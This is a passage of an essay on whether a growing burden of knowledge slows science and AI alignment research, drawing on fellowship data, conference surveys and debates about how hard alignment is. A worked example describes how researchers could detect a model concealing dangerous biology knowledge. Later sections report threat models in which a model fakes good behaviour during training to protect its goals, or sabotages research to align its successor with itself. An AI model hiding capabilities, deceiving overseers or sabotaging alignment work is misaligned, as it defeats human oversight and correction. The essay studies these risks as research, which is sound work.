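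Rough arithmetic suggests that the burden is too small to account for most of a fall in research productivity like the one in Moore's Law. If the near-doubling of team size in science came entirely from narrower expertise, so that breadth halved, each researcher would have 29% fewer ideas in Jones's model with β at 0.5. If every team member also spent as long on a paper as a lone author would, which the model leaves out, the remaining output per person would halve. If longer training then took three years out of a 35-year career, researchers would end up about a third as productive as before.

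That would be a serious loss, but it would require only three times as many researchers, and chipmakers needed eighteen times as many. Closing the gap would take a β of about 3, which means that someone with half the breadth would have only an eighth as many ideas. The calculation combines figures from different fields and periods. It may understate the loss, because chip design may have had a heavier burden than most fields and friction within teams would add to it. It may also overstate the loss, because it attributes all the growth in teams to the burden, whereas the estimate from the Soviet experiment is that new knowledge caused about a quarter of it. Unless breadth matters far more for having ideas than this example assumes, something else must explain most of the decline.

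### The pivot penalty

The burden could also slow science by keeping people from moving to where they would be most useful. In a 2025 *Nature* study of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their past work, the less impact their new work has. They call this the "pivot penalty". According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the penalty appears in every field and at every career stage, and has become more noticeable over time.

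If newcomers to a field had more and more to learn, one would expect the penalty to grow. But impact also depends on how other researchers receive the work. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern, and faults the research for paying too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. Reputation may matter too. People who change discipline face a disadvantage even in doctoral admissions, so some of the penalty may fall on outsiders whose work is good.

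The two explanations imply different remedies. *Nature* responded with an editorial arguing that science should encourage and reward willingness to explore new fields. Rewards would help if researchers stay put because they fear a new audience will ignore them. But if researchers do worse after moving because they don't know enough about the new field, rewards alone would mostly produce more weak papers, and it would be better to pair researchers with someone who knows the field.

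### Knowledge that people no longer have to learn

Tabarrok's main objection is that new discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. For centuries astronomers refined Ptolemy's Earth-centred model by fitting epicycles, small circles added to the main orbits, to more and more observations. By the 15th century, he argues, it took a lifetime to master the models and improve one of them. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, the next big improvement was to replace circular orbits with ellipses, which required no knowledge of Ptolemy's epicycles. Tabarrok sees the same pattern where chemistry replaced alchemy and symbolic equations replaced Greek geometric algebra. Gilliam, who writes about the history of research and once accepted the burden hypothesis, also calls it "flimsy" from a historical perspective.

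The astronomical example is more complicated than this suggests. Copernicus kept epicycles in his full system. Kepler, who introduced the ellipses, knew the older models well and relied on Tycho Brahe's years of careful measurements. His discovery spared later students much of what he had needed to learn. So a simplifying theory can lighten the burden for the next generation, even if finding it requires mastering the older work. Not every new theory does this, since physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before relativity.

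Jones's model can accommodate all this, since depth may fall in it if new ideas simplify old ones quickly enough. Whether they do could vary by field and decade. Mathematicians are always looking for shorter proofs and more general theorems, yet their expertise narrowed from the 1940s to about 1990, so simplification evidently wasn't enough to prevent that. It might have contributed to the levelling-off afterwards, which Borjas and Doran attribute to teamwork.

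Tabarrok also points out that people can use knowledge they don't have themselves. A software entrepreneur doesn't need to understand chip design or the history of computing, because anyone can buy a laptop. Scientists likewise use electron microscopes and protein synthesizers they couldn't build themselves. He thinks this trade in tools is the most common form of specialization, and that it speeds up research.

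This is a good reason not to count all the knowledge behind a discovery as part of its burden. The citation trees that Jones uses to measure depth will include a lot of knowledge that inventors bought ready-made in their tools. But a tool replaces expertise only when someone has packaged the knowledge so that people can use it without being experts, and people at the frontier often need knowledge that nobody has packaged yet. In 1970, Intel could not buy the skill of turning Hoff's architecture into a chip, and Diaconis could not have learned from any instrument that Soviet mathematicians had worked on his problem.

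Finally, Tabarrok argues that ageing researchers, larger teams and narrower careers could all result from decay in academic institutions. Funders avoid risk and reward incremental, labour-intensive work. Established scientists review one another's applications, and universities add hurdles as the number of applicants grows. If institutions are the cause, reform could reverse these trends, whereas a burden of knowledge would persist however well universities were run.

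Institutional decay doesn't easily explain why teams grow. Teams have also grown on patents owned by corporations, which don't depend on academic grants, and after 1990 they grew faster in the parts of mathematics where the Soviets had been strong. Institutional decay is much harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in research productivity, because the Soviet experiment measured team size and breadth, not the pace of discovery. Tabarrok himself grants that the burden of knowledge neatly explains the trends in age, teams and specialization, but he doubts that it explains much of the fall in productivity. The arithmetic on Moore's Law also suggests that its contribution to that fall is small.

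### What would show a burden in a single field

An average across science is a poor guide to any one field. Jones's model predicts that people will learn more but cover less. To look for this in a particular field, one could compare what successive generations studied and how many of the field's specialties each person could contribute to. Larger teams would support the case only if their members supplied different expertise, because people who all know the same things are only dividing the work.

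To show that the burden slows the field, one would also have to find work that is stuck for lack of knowledge that already exists, like Diaconis's problem or the microprocessor before Faggin arrived. A researcher could collect stalled projects and record what eventually got them moving. Narrow expertise was the obstacle if it was usually a person from another specialty, but not if it was more often money, equipment or computing power. If people who already knew everything relevant were also stuck, the problems were simply hard.

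Another sudden inflow of knowledge like the Soviet one would offer a further test, if someone measured the field's output as well as the size of its teams. New knowledge can speed research up even as it adds to what people have to learn, as it did for Diaconis, so larger teams alone wouldn't show a slowdown. Researchers in the affected subfield would also have to produce a smaller amount of sound work than those in similar subfields that the inflow didn't reach.

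The most direct test would randomly assign collaborators to researchers whose projects call for knowledge outside their own specialties. Half would get a collaborator who has that knowledge, and the other half would get an equally able one from their own specialty, so that both groups gain an extra person. If the two groups then finish about the same amount of sound work, missing knowledge was not what held them back.

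## What alignment researchers need to know, and signs of a burden in the field

A short alignment question can require half a dozen kinds of expertise. Suppose a developer tests a new model on questions about dangerous biology, and it gets 40% of them right. That is reassuring if the model can't answer the rest, but not if it can and is hiding that ability. The example below uses made-up numbers to show what it would take to find out which is true.

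### What one question requires

Someone who understands training methods could train the model further on the correct answers to a few dozen of the questions, then test it on the rest. If its score on the rest jumps to 75%, it probably knew the material already, because a few dozen answers are too few to teach a whole subject. But the extra training might only have taught it the format of the test, so the researcher should give the same training to a second model known to lack the knowledge. A researcher without this expertise could also mistake the effects of ordinary training for strategic behavior. Developers train models to be cautious about dangerous topics, which can make their answers vague or wrong.

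Researchers can look for the knowledge directly through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They record the model's internal activity as it processes each question, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from that activity. If the probe gets 70% of new questions right, the information is somewhere inside the model. But a probe can pick up patterns that the model doesn't use to answer, so researchers also have to alter the relevant activity and see whether the answers change.

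Even then, a model might fail to use what it knows for many reasons, and separating them requires careful experimental design. The researcher could tell the model in half the runs that a high score will lead the developer to restrict it, and in the other half that the score has no consequences. The two instructions must match in length, tone and difficulty, or the experiment may only measure the effect of a longer prompt. Whoever interprets ambiguous answers shouldn't know which instruction the model received. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper warning that research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research from 50 years ago. The paper's concern is that people who already fear rogue AI will read too much into what models do.

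Researchers need statistics to interpret the scores. Say the model gets 46% right when nothing is at stake and 40% when a high score would have bad consequences, with 200 different questions in each condition. The standard error of that difference is about five percentage points, so a gap of six could easily be chance. The risk of being misled by chance is greater if a researcher tries 20 pairs of instructions and reports only the widest gap. Even if the instructions make no difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons will pass the usual 5% test of significance.

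Software errors can look like concealment too. If the high-stakes instruction leads the model to write "Option B" instead of "B", a grading program that looks for a single letter will mark correct answers wrong. The score then falls in the condition where the researcher expected it to fall, so the researcher is less likely to suspect a bug.

Finally, researchers need to define concealment, which is a question for the theory of agency, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. On one reasonable definition, a system conceals a fact if it has the information and withholds it because of the effect on whoever is listening. This definition makes the comparison between high and low stakes worth running. Without it, researchers could mistake any gap between what a model contains and what it outputs for deception. For example, a model playing someone ignorant of biology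 also gives wrong answers to questions it could answer.

Nobody needs to be a specialist in all six areas, and the project in the example also needs a biologist to write the questions. A competent programmer can fit a probe with existing software, and an introductory course covers the statistics. But some mistakes cross specialties, which makes the work harder to divide. Extra training may change the internal activity that the probe reads, so a probe fitted before the training can fail afterwards for reasons unrelated to concealment. If the person who did the training and the person who built the probe each know only their own part, they may miss this, so a team needs at least one member who knows enough about both.

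### Who enters the field, and how quickly they contribute

There aren't many people to fill such teams. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from an estimate of about 300 in 2022. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment and includes work on security and preventing misuse. McAleese listed 70 organizations, 67 of them still active, and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. His estimates for large companies are less reliable because many of their staff work on safety only part of the time. Readers thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low.

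The apparent doubling is less reliable than either total, because the 2025 list included organizations that the earlier one had missed, which exaggerates growth. McAleese's estimate from the 2025 list alone, 21% a year, understates growth because it assumes that every organization has always had its current number of staff, which inflates the totals for the early years.

Teams in Jones's model can always find the missing specialist, but teams in a field of several hundred people may not, because some combinations of skills may exist in only a handful of people or in nobody.

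More people want to join the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for ten to twelve weeks, received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort. It has few formal requirements. Under the entry rules in MATS's *Summer 2025*, applicants must be at least 18 but don't need any experience of AI safety. For autumn 2026, MATS also welcomed technical researchers who had never worked in machine learning.

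Longer training is the first of Jones's three signs, and the evidence for it here is thin. The MATS figures cover applicants' education but not their age. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then dropping to 8% in summer 2026. The drop may only reflect a change in record-keeping, because education data is missing for a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants, compared with at most 2% in earlier cohorts. The earlier rise could mean that the work now demands more preparation, or equally that AI safety has become more popular with people who were doing doctorates anyway.

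Doctorates have been less common among participants than among applicants. In summer 2023, MATS reported that 13% of its scholars had a PhD and 88% had at least a bachelor's degree. The following winter, it reported that 10% had a PhD and nearly half were still studying for a degree. Many people therefore begin alignment research before finishing their formal education.

They also publish soon afterwards. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of the early alumni who answered a survey had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. These posts have to meet a lower standard than conference papers. A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, found that about 64% of 106 alumni had published something since taking part. Of the 33 in the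 two most recent groups, 12 had published something, but only six had a paper at a leading conference.

Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, and MATS accepts only about one applicant in twenty. So the figures show that some talented people can contribute within months, but they don't show that a typical newcomer can. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé. If credentials matter nearly as much as skill, some of the time that appears to go to training may go to earning other people's confidence.

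### Whether expertise is narrowing

A direct test of whether alignment researchers' work is becoming narrower would compare how many specialties individual researchers contribute to in each generation. The available studies of AI safety look at other things, such as conference topics and co-authorship.

Alignment research has distinct specialties. MATS (2026) analysed which applicants its mentors preferred and found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in control and oversight, who work on keeping models in check and supervising what they do, cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Written applications predicted performance poorly, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. However, only admitted applicants receive ratings, and they are more alike than the whole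 applicant pool, which weakens any such relationship. A degree or a list of past topics may therefore be a poor measure of the breadth of someone's useful knowledge.

The mix of topics at conferences has changed a great deal. Silva and Oduro (2026) wrote *Whose Safety?* mainly to measure how little AI safety research addresses racism and harm to Black people. They had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, and their counts also show which kinds of safety research have grown. The approximate numbers of papers below are calculated from their shares and yearly totals.

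| Type of safety research | 2020 (34 papers) | 2025 (1,282 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding models | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (769) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |

The share of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell sharply because the rest of the field grew while the number of these papers stayed very small and barely changed. Silva and Oduro warn that the 2020 shares are unstable because they are based on only 34 papers. Their data leave out workshops, preprints and forums, where theorists may publish more of their work.

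Still, the change affects what a newcomer is likely to learn. In 2025, only about one safety paper in 160 at these conferences was on agent foundations, the category closest to the theory needed for the concealment example. Papers on scheming and deception were also rare, with 14 in six years. Methods were fairly uniform too. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and 1% on studies of people, compared with 69% and 11% of AI ethics papers. However, a narrow literature doesn't show that researchers' knowledge is narrow, since someone who publishes only on interpretability may know plenty about other things.

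### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics is the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It overlaps with AI safety, since both deal with opaque models and human oversight, but the two fields have largely separate communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find the papers, then labelled each one safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords it contained. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers. Two authors have a tie if they have written a paper together.

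Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaboration ties stay within either safety or ethics. Judging by the separate percentages for each group, the figure would be about 51% if the same authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field. The divide is therefore real, but the 83.1% figure needs some care because it covers only authors with at least two papers in the collection. These authors make up 22% of the total, and Roytburg and Miller label 51% of them as mixed. The overall figure matches the figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if the calculation uses only two groups, so it appears either to leave out ties to mixed authors or to assign each of those authors to one side. If it leaves them out, it omits the people most likely to connect the two fields.

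Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 53% of the paths. Most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators, which many research networks would also have.

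The results also depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both collections. The two classifications mostly agreed about ethics, but of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% in that category. It assigned most of the rest to general machine learning or to the reliability of ordinary AI systems.

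The divide is not a good measure of the burden of knowledge. Researchers may stay on one side because they, or their funders and employers, disagree with the other side about which harms matter most. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. A burden would be a better explanation if researchers on one side wanted to use the other's methods but couldn't learn them in a reasonable time. Co-authorship data can't show whether this is the case.

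The separation between alignment researchers and academia may also have causes other than a burden of knowledge. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. A burden of knowledge could explain why the newcomers don't know the older work, but so could insularity, if they never looked for it. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside academia give for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Only the second reason involves missing knowledge, which an experienced co-author could supply.

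Insularity has some advantages. People who know one another can start a project with a message and don't have to wait months for reviewers. But they get less criticism from people who might recognize an old mistake.

### Larger teams

The third sign, growth in team size, is clear in AI as a whole. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) examined about 127,000 AI preprints. The average number of authors rose 27%, from 4.38 in 2021 to 5.55 in 2025. Teams grew most on papers written entirely within companies, from 4.63 authors to 7.73. On papers from universities alone, they grew from 3.84 to 4.77.

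Maganur and Kejriwal estimate that purely academic papers account for about 54% of the overall increase, collaborations between industry and universities for 29% and purely industrial papers for 17%. These figures conflict with their own view that the increase came mainly from industry and collaborations. They couldn't identify the institutions behind many of the papers, so the estimates divide those papers among the known categories. Companies' teams grew faster, but companies on their own write fewer than one in ten of the papers.

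That makes industry growth an incomplete explanation, but it doesn't show that knowledge is the cause. Training and testing large models takes a lot of engineering, at universities as well as companies, and the extra people may be there to write code, run experiments or label data. In the concealment example, a second programmer would speed up the work without adding new expertise, whereas a statistician might change its conclusion. Either would add one to the author count, so statements of who did what would help to tell them apart, particularly if they recorded which skills each person brought.

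These figures are also for AI in general. Alignment could differ in either direction, because its theoretical work needs little equipment while experiments on the largest models need a lot.

### A shallow literature on deep foundations

One can read all this as evidence that alignment has hardly any burden of knowledge. Ten major conferences published only 900 safety papers from 2020 through 2024, by Silva and Oduro's narrow definition. A determined reader could have read the important ones in a few months. Newcomers without a doctorate, and some without a background in machine learning, publish quickly.

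The opposite reading starts from the subjects that alignment borrows from. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found close links to control theory, reliability engineering and computer security, all much older than AI safety. Machine learning also draws on older subjects. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 30% of machine learning's citations go to statistical disciplines. A newcomer who contributes within months has usually already spent years on mathematics, computing or another subject, as Shima had before designing calculators.

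But alignment researchers may not need to master the deep fields they borrow from, and even if they need to know a lot, that amount may not be growing. Li and colleagues find that AI papers have cited about the same range of disciplines since 2000. If alignment is similar, it has always drawn on many subjects, and people entering today don't need many more of them than their predecessors did. They may still need to know more about each subject, which counting disciplines wouldn't show.

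Fast-changing methods complicate both readings. In 2025, the ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers, more than in the previous five years combined, and the topics had shifted heavily towards attacking and constraining language models. Li and colleagues also find that AI papers now reach 25 citations in about 700 days, down from 1,150, although online preprints and the growing number of papers probably explain some of the drop.

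Newcomers can skip outdated methods, but researchers already in the field have to keep replacing what they know. If it takes two years to learn the necessary methods and a quarter of them become obsolete each year, staying current takes six months of every year. Jones's model doesn't include this relearning, since its innovators do all their learning at the start. It would take up as much of experienced researchers' time as newcomers', and it could leave them little time to broaden their expertise even if the amount they needed to know never grew.

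On balance, the evidence better fits a field that has always needed broad expertise than one where the burden is clearly growing. Newcomers can start quickly on narrow problems. But a lack of breadth is most likely to do damage on questions like the one about concealment, and how quickly people enter the field is a poor measure of how well they answer such questions.

### How to test for a burden in alignment

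None of these studies tests whether narrow expertise slows alignment research. A fellowship such as MATS, with about 120 places in each cohort, would be a good place to test this. At the start, the organizers would give every fellow several write-ups of research on concealment containing planted errors. One might have a faulty grading program, another a probe with no check on whether the model uses the information the probe detects, and a third a conclusion that confuses role-play with deception. The kinds of errors each fellow caught would measure breadth more directly than degrees or publications. Repeating the exercise every year, with updated methods but errors of similar difficulty, would show whether newcomers were becoming narrower.

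The organizers would then randomly assign the fellows to three groups. As in the test proposed above for science in general, fellows in the first group would get a partner who knew what they lacked, and those in the second would get an equally able partner who shared their strengths. Those in the third would get an engineer to build whatever they specified. After the fellowship, independent researchers would try to reproduce each project's main result and look for mistakes in it. Mentors' ratings would be less useful, because MATS finds that their separate scores mostly reflect a single overall impression.

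If the first group produced more sound results than the second, missing knowledge was holding fellows back. If the third group did best, engineering was holding them back more. One cohort would probably be too small to tell. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect. Running it over four cohorts would lower that threshold to about 0.3.

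## Other limits on alignment progress

That experiment could also find little difference between the groups, because something other than missing knowledge or engineering may be slowing alignment research. People in the field blame researchers who don't build on one another's work, rewards for solving easy problems, too few supervisors, too little computing power and access to models, and the difficulty of the problems. To compare these explanations, suppose every alignment researcher suddenly had all the breadth of expertise they wanted. If narrow expertise is the main limit, sound results should come faster, especially on questions like the one about concealment. If one of the other explanations is right, the effect should be smaller or of a different kind.

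### Researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observed that people able to lead research tend to start a new programme when they arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's most influential thinkers, didn't speed each other up, and later arrivals didn't speed up either of them. Soares guessed that good assistants might make a leader twice as fast. He had also tried several ways of getting leaders to work towards the same goal, without success.

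His explanation is that there are many possible approaches and no agreed framework for choosing among them. Researchers have to rely on intuition, and their intuitions differ so much that two people rarely find the same approach promising.

In his simplest model, a hundred people pursuing a hundred approaches take as long as one person, because every approach takes exactly 30 years of study to work. If the times vary, the field only has to wait for the quickest. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average, and its chance of succeeding in the next year stays the same however long it has been studied. Ten people working on separate approaches can then expect the first success after three years, which is as fast as if their work stacked perfectly.

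That assumption is too generous, since it means that someone with 20 years of work behind them is no closer to success than a beginner. If each approach instead needs 20 years of groundwork, followed by a random wait averaging 10 years, ten people can expect the first success after 21 years. How much stacking matters therefore depends on how much groundwork nobody can skip or share. Soares thinks there is a lot, citing Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He accepts that observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people.

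The history of the field gives Soares some support. A co-author of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) recalled that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years, as one would expect without a settled framework. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's training, checking its outputs and adjusting again. (That is nearly as many people as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety, presumably because Arb includes staff whom others would call ordinary model trainers.) These people share methods and measurements, so they can build on one another's work. Soares's claim is much more plausible for conceptual research, and even there habit may be part of the cause, since people who post on a forum can reinvent earlier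 work that a journal would expect them to extend.

If Soares is right, broader knowledge would mostly lead researchers to start more programmes. Someone who had just learned economics and learning theory would see one more approach to try. But they might also notice that two existing programmes were working on the same problem in different vocabularies, and this is the main way breadth could help researchers combine their efforts.

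### Rewards for easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks newcomers drift towards the same easy work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two graduates entering the field. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and keeps his funding.

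A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on a core problem and 100 on a tractable one, and after a year 5% of the first group and 80% of the second have results. If everyone without results leaves, 80 of the remaining 85 people (94%) are working on the tractable problem, even though nobody decided that it mattered more.

Wentworth adds that people glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, turn to something easier and then find a reason why the easier work is useful. Companies also select among safety experts, because an executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer the one whose views are most compatible with doing so.

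The post assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and leaves the argument for that to other writing. The review's companion website allows a rough check, because it sorts the research agendas of 2025 by which of 13 "orthodox" problems they could address. David Dalrymple, now a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, drew up the list of problems in 2023.

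| Problem | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals that a model learns in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| Capable systems have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Plans that would prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

These counts suggest that the field doesn't simply ignore its central problems, since fooling human supervisors is close to what defeated Alice. But they record which problems agendas could address, not how much progress has been made, and an agenda with three people counts as much as one with three hundred. Most of the staff may still be working on the more tractable problems. Arb says iterative alignment relies on many hopeful assumptions, including that models can't easily deceive people without practice. If that assumption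 is false, much of the work doesn't address the problem that the critics care about most.

A year later, a critical reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth criticizes is correct prioritization, because it makes sense to work where progress is possible. The reviewer also accused him of factual errors, including about the technical background of MATS scholars. A second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. His model explains how a field could end up with bad priorities without anyone noticing, but showing that this has happened in alignment requires separate evidence.

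His remedy is surprisingly close to what the burden of knowledge would suggest. He wants to recruit people about as able and technically knowledgeable as a physics postdoc, because in his experience they can see ways to approach the hard problems, and he has found no substitute for years of technical study. If Alice failed because she lacked knowledge, more breadth would help her. In the example, raising the success rate on the core problem from 5% to 20% would leave four times as many people working on it. If she left because nobody rewards slow work, more breadth would produce more papers but no more progress on the core problems.

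### Too few people to supervise newcomers

The field has plenty of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, three or four times McAleese's estimate of the number of people working on technical AI safety in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places unfilled.

Alignment research appears to be short of people who can supervise junior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organizations therefore hire people who need hardly any guidance. They rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, which must make it harder for outsiders to get in.

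Supervision can limit the field's growth however many people apply. If a mentor can train three newcomers at a time, and each newcomer takes four years to become a mentor, the number of mentors can at most quadruple every four years, which is 41% a year. It will grow more slowly if some trainees leave.

Managers are also scarce. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck", partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. This evidence is not fully independent of the interview study, because the article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who also guided that study. However, 80,000 Hours reports hearing similar things from other leaders.

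Part of the shortage also comes from organizations' own choices. MATS Research found that some large organizations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits prevented it. At each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff. These companies could move experienced engineers into safety work, even if not all of those engineers would make good mentors.

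If researchers had unlimited breadth of knowledge, newcomers would need less teaching and supervisors could take on more of them. But MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. It is the ability to pick promising directions and judge how much to attempt without constant guidance. Taste is partly knowledge, so a shortage of mentors is partly a burden of knowledge, but people acquire this kind of knowledge by working beside someone who has it. The shortage of managers is a different problem, because a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher.

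### Computing power and access to models

In the concealment example, researchers had to retrain the model and read its internal activity. Someone who can only send the model questions over the internet can't do either, however much they know about interpretability. Likewise, knowing more doesn't let a team do more training runs than the five a month it can afford, though people with broader knowledge might choose better ones.

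The evidence that computing power limits research is mixed. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, in *Resource Democratization* (2024), surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power. A report on the same survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that academics worried no more about computing power than people in industry did, but that heavy users of it worried more. The survey covers AI in general and predates today's models, so it is weak evidence about researchers who want to experiment on the largest ones. The UK government thinks alignment researchers need help with computing power, and announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for the programme that went on to fund AISI's 60 projects. Shared equally, that would be at most about £83,000 per project, which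 is useful for a university group but very small next to what a large AI company spends.

Access to models is a clearer problem. In interviews for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), researchers said that lack of access frequently limited their work, though the kind of access they needed varied greatly by subject. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) warns of a growing gap between what AI companies' own employees can use and what outside safety researchers can. Its author had not seen outsiders complain that models refused to help with safety work, but commenters on the post did, and one reported that safeguards against hacking had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling models.

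Outside testers also lack time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some had only days to examine a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with a cap on usage, so they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

If access to models and computing power is the main limit for these researchers, even unlimited breadth of knowledge would help them little. It would still help theorists, who need neither the models nor much computing power, and researchers inside the companies, who already have both. Access therefore can't be the main limit for the whole field.

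### Problems that may simply be hard

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's own alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale of difficulty devised by his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from building a steam engine, where people can find faults and fix them, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, which computer scientists have failed to do for decades. Hubinger considered the models of the time fairly well aligned, but he thought it still very possible that alignment would be as hard as Apollo, because researchers had not yet faced the hard parts.

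One hard part of alignment is overseeing a system more capable than its overseers. People can correct a model and try again if they can read what it did and recognize its mistakes, but when its work is too complex or its errors too subtle for them, they don't know which outputs to correct.

The other is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger gave three ways in which this might go catastrophically wrong:

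- Training on text alone might produce a model with harmful goals. He put this at 5–10%, and had lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025.
- Further training might bring out a harmful character among the many that a model can imitate (10–15%). This had already happened, but only in easy cases, where the model wrote its bad intentions down in its reasoning.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward gathering money and influence (20–25%). A model that came to want these things would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals. Developers had done little such training, but he expected them to do more.

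The best reply comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. He thinks that no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over, and that each well-aligned model can help supervise a slightly more capable successor.

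Hubinger answers that a misaligned model needn't take over by itself. If developers use it to design the next model, it could sabotage the research and align its successor to its own goals. He also expects the gap between successive models to widen, because capabilities are growing exponentially. Another commenter, who worked on an index of AI capabilities, points out that this depends on the units, since capabilities rise linearly on that index. Hubinger agrees that the measurement is tricky. His point about sabotage doesn't depend on how capabilities are measured and seems the stronger of the two.

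Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in the same article that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

How much breadth would help depends on where alignment falls on Olah's scale. If it is like the steam engine, trial and error will probably be enough. If it is like Apollo, breadth could be very valuable, because Apollo had to combine many existing specialties. Hubinger's list of what the field needs ranges from interpretability to predicting how training generalizes. If alignment is like P versus NP, even people who know everything relevant may be stuck, and extra breadth would make little difference.

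### Comparing the predictions

| Main limit | What unlimited breadth would do | What we observe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow expertise | Speed up sound results, including on core problems | Questions that need many specialties, but no count of projects stuck for lack of one |
| No shared framework | Multiply separate programmes | Rapid turnover of agendas, but hundreds of people sharing one approach |
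| Rewards for easy problems | Raise output without progress on core problems | Fast growth in papers, and many agendas that at least aim at core problems |
| Too few supervisors | Reduce teaching, with hiring still slow | Thousands of fellows and very selective employers |
| Computing power and access | Change little outside theory | Outsiders who can't run the tests they want |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Change little on the hardest problems | Company researchers who think the hardest part is still to come |

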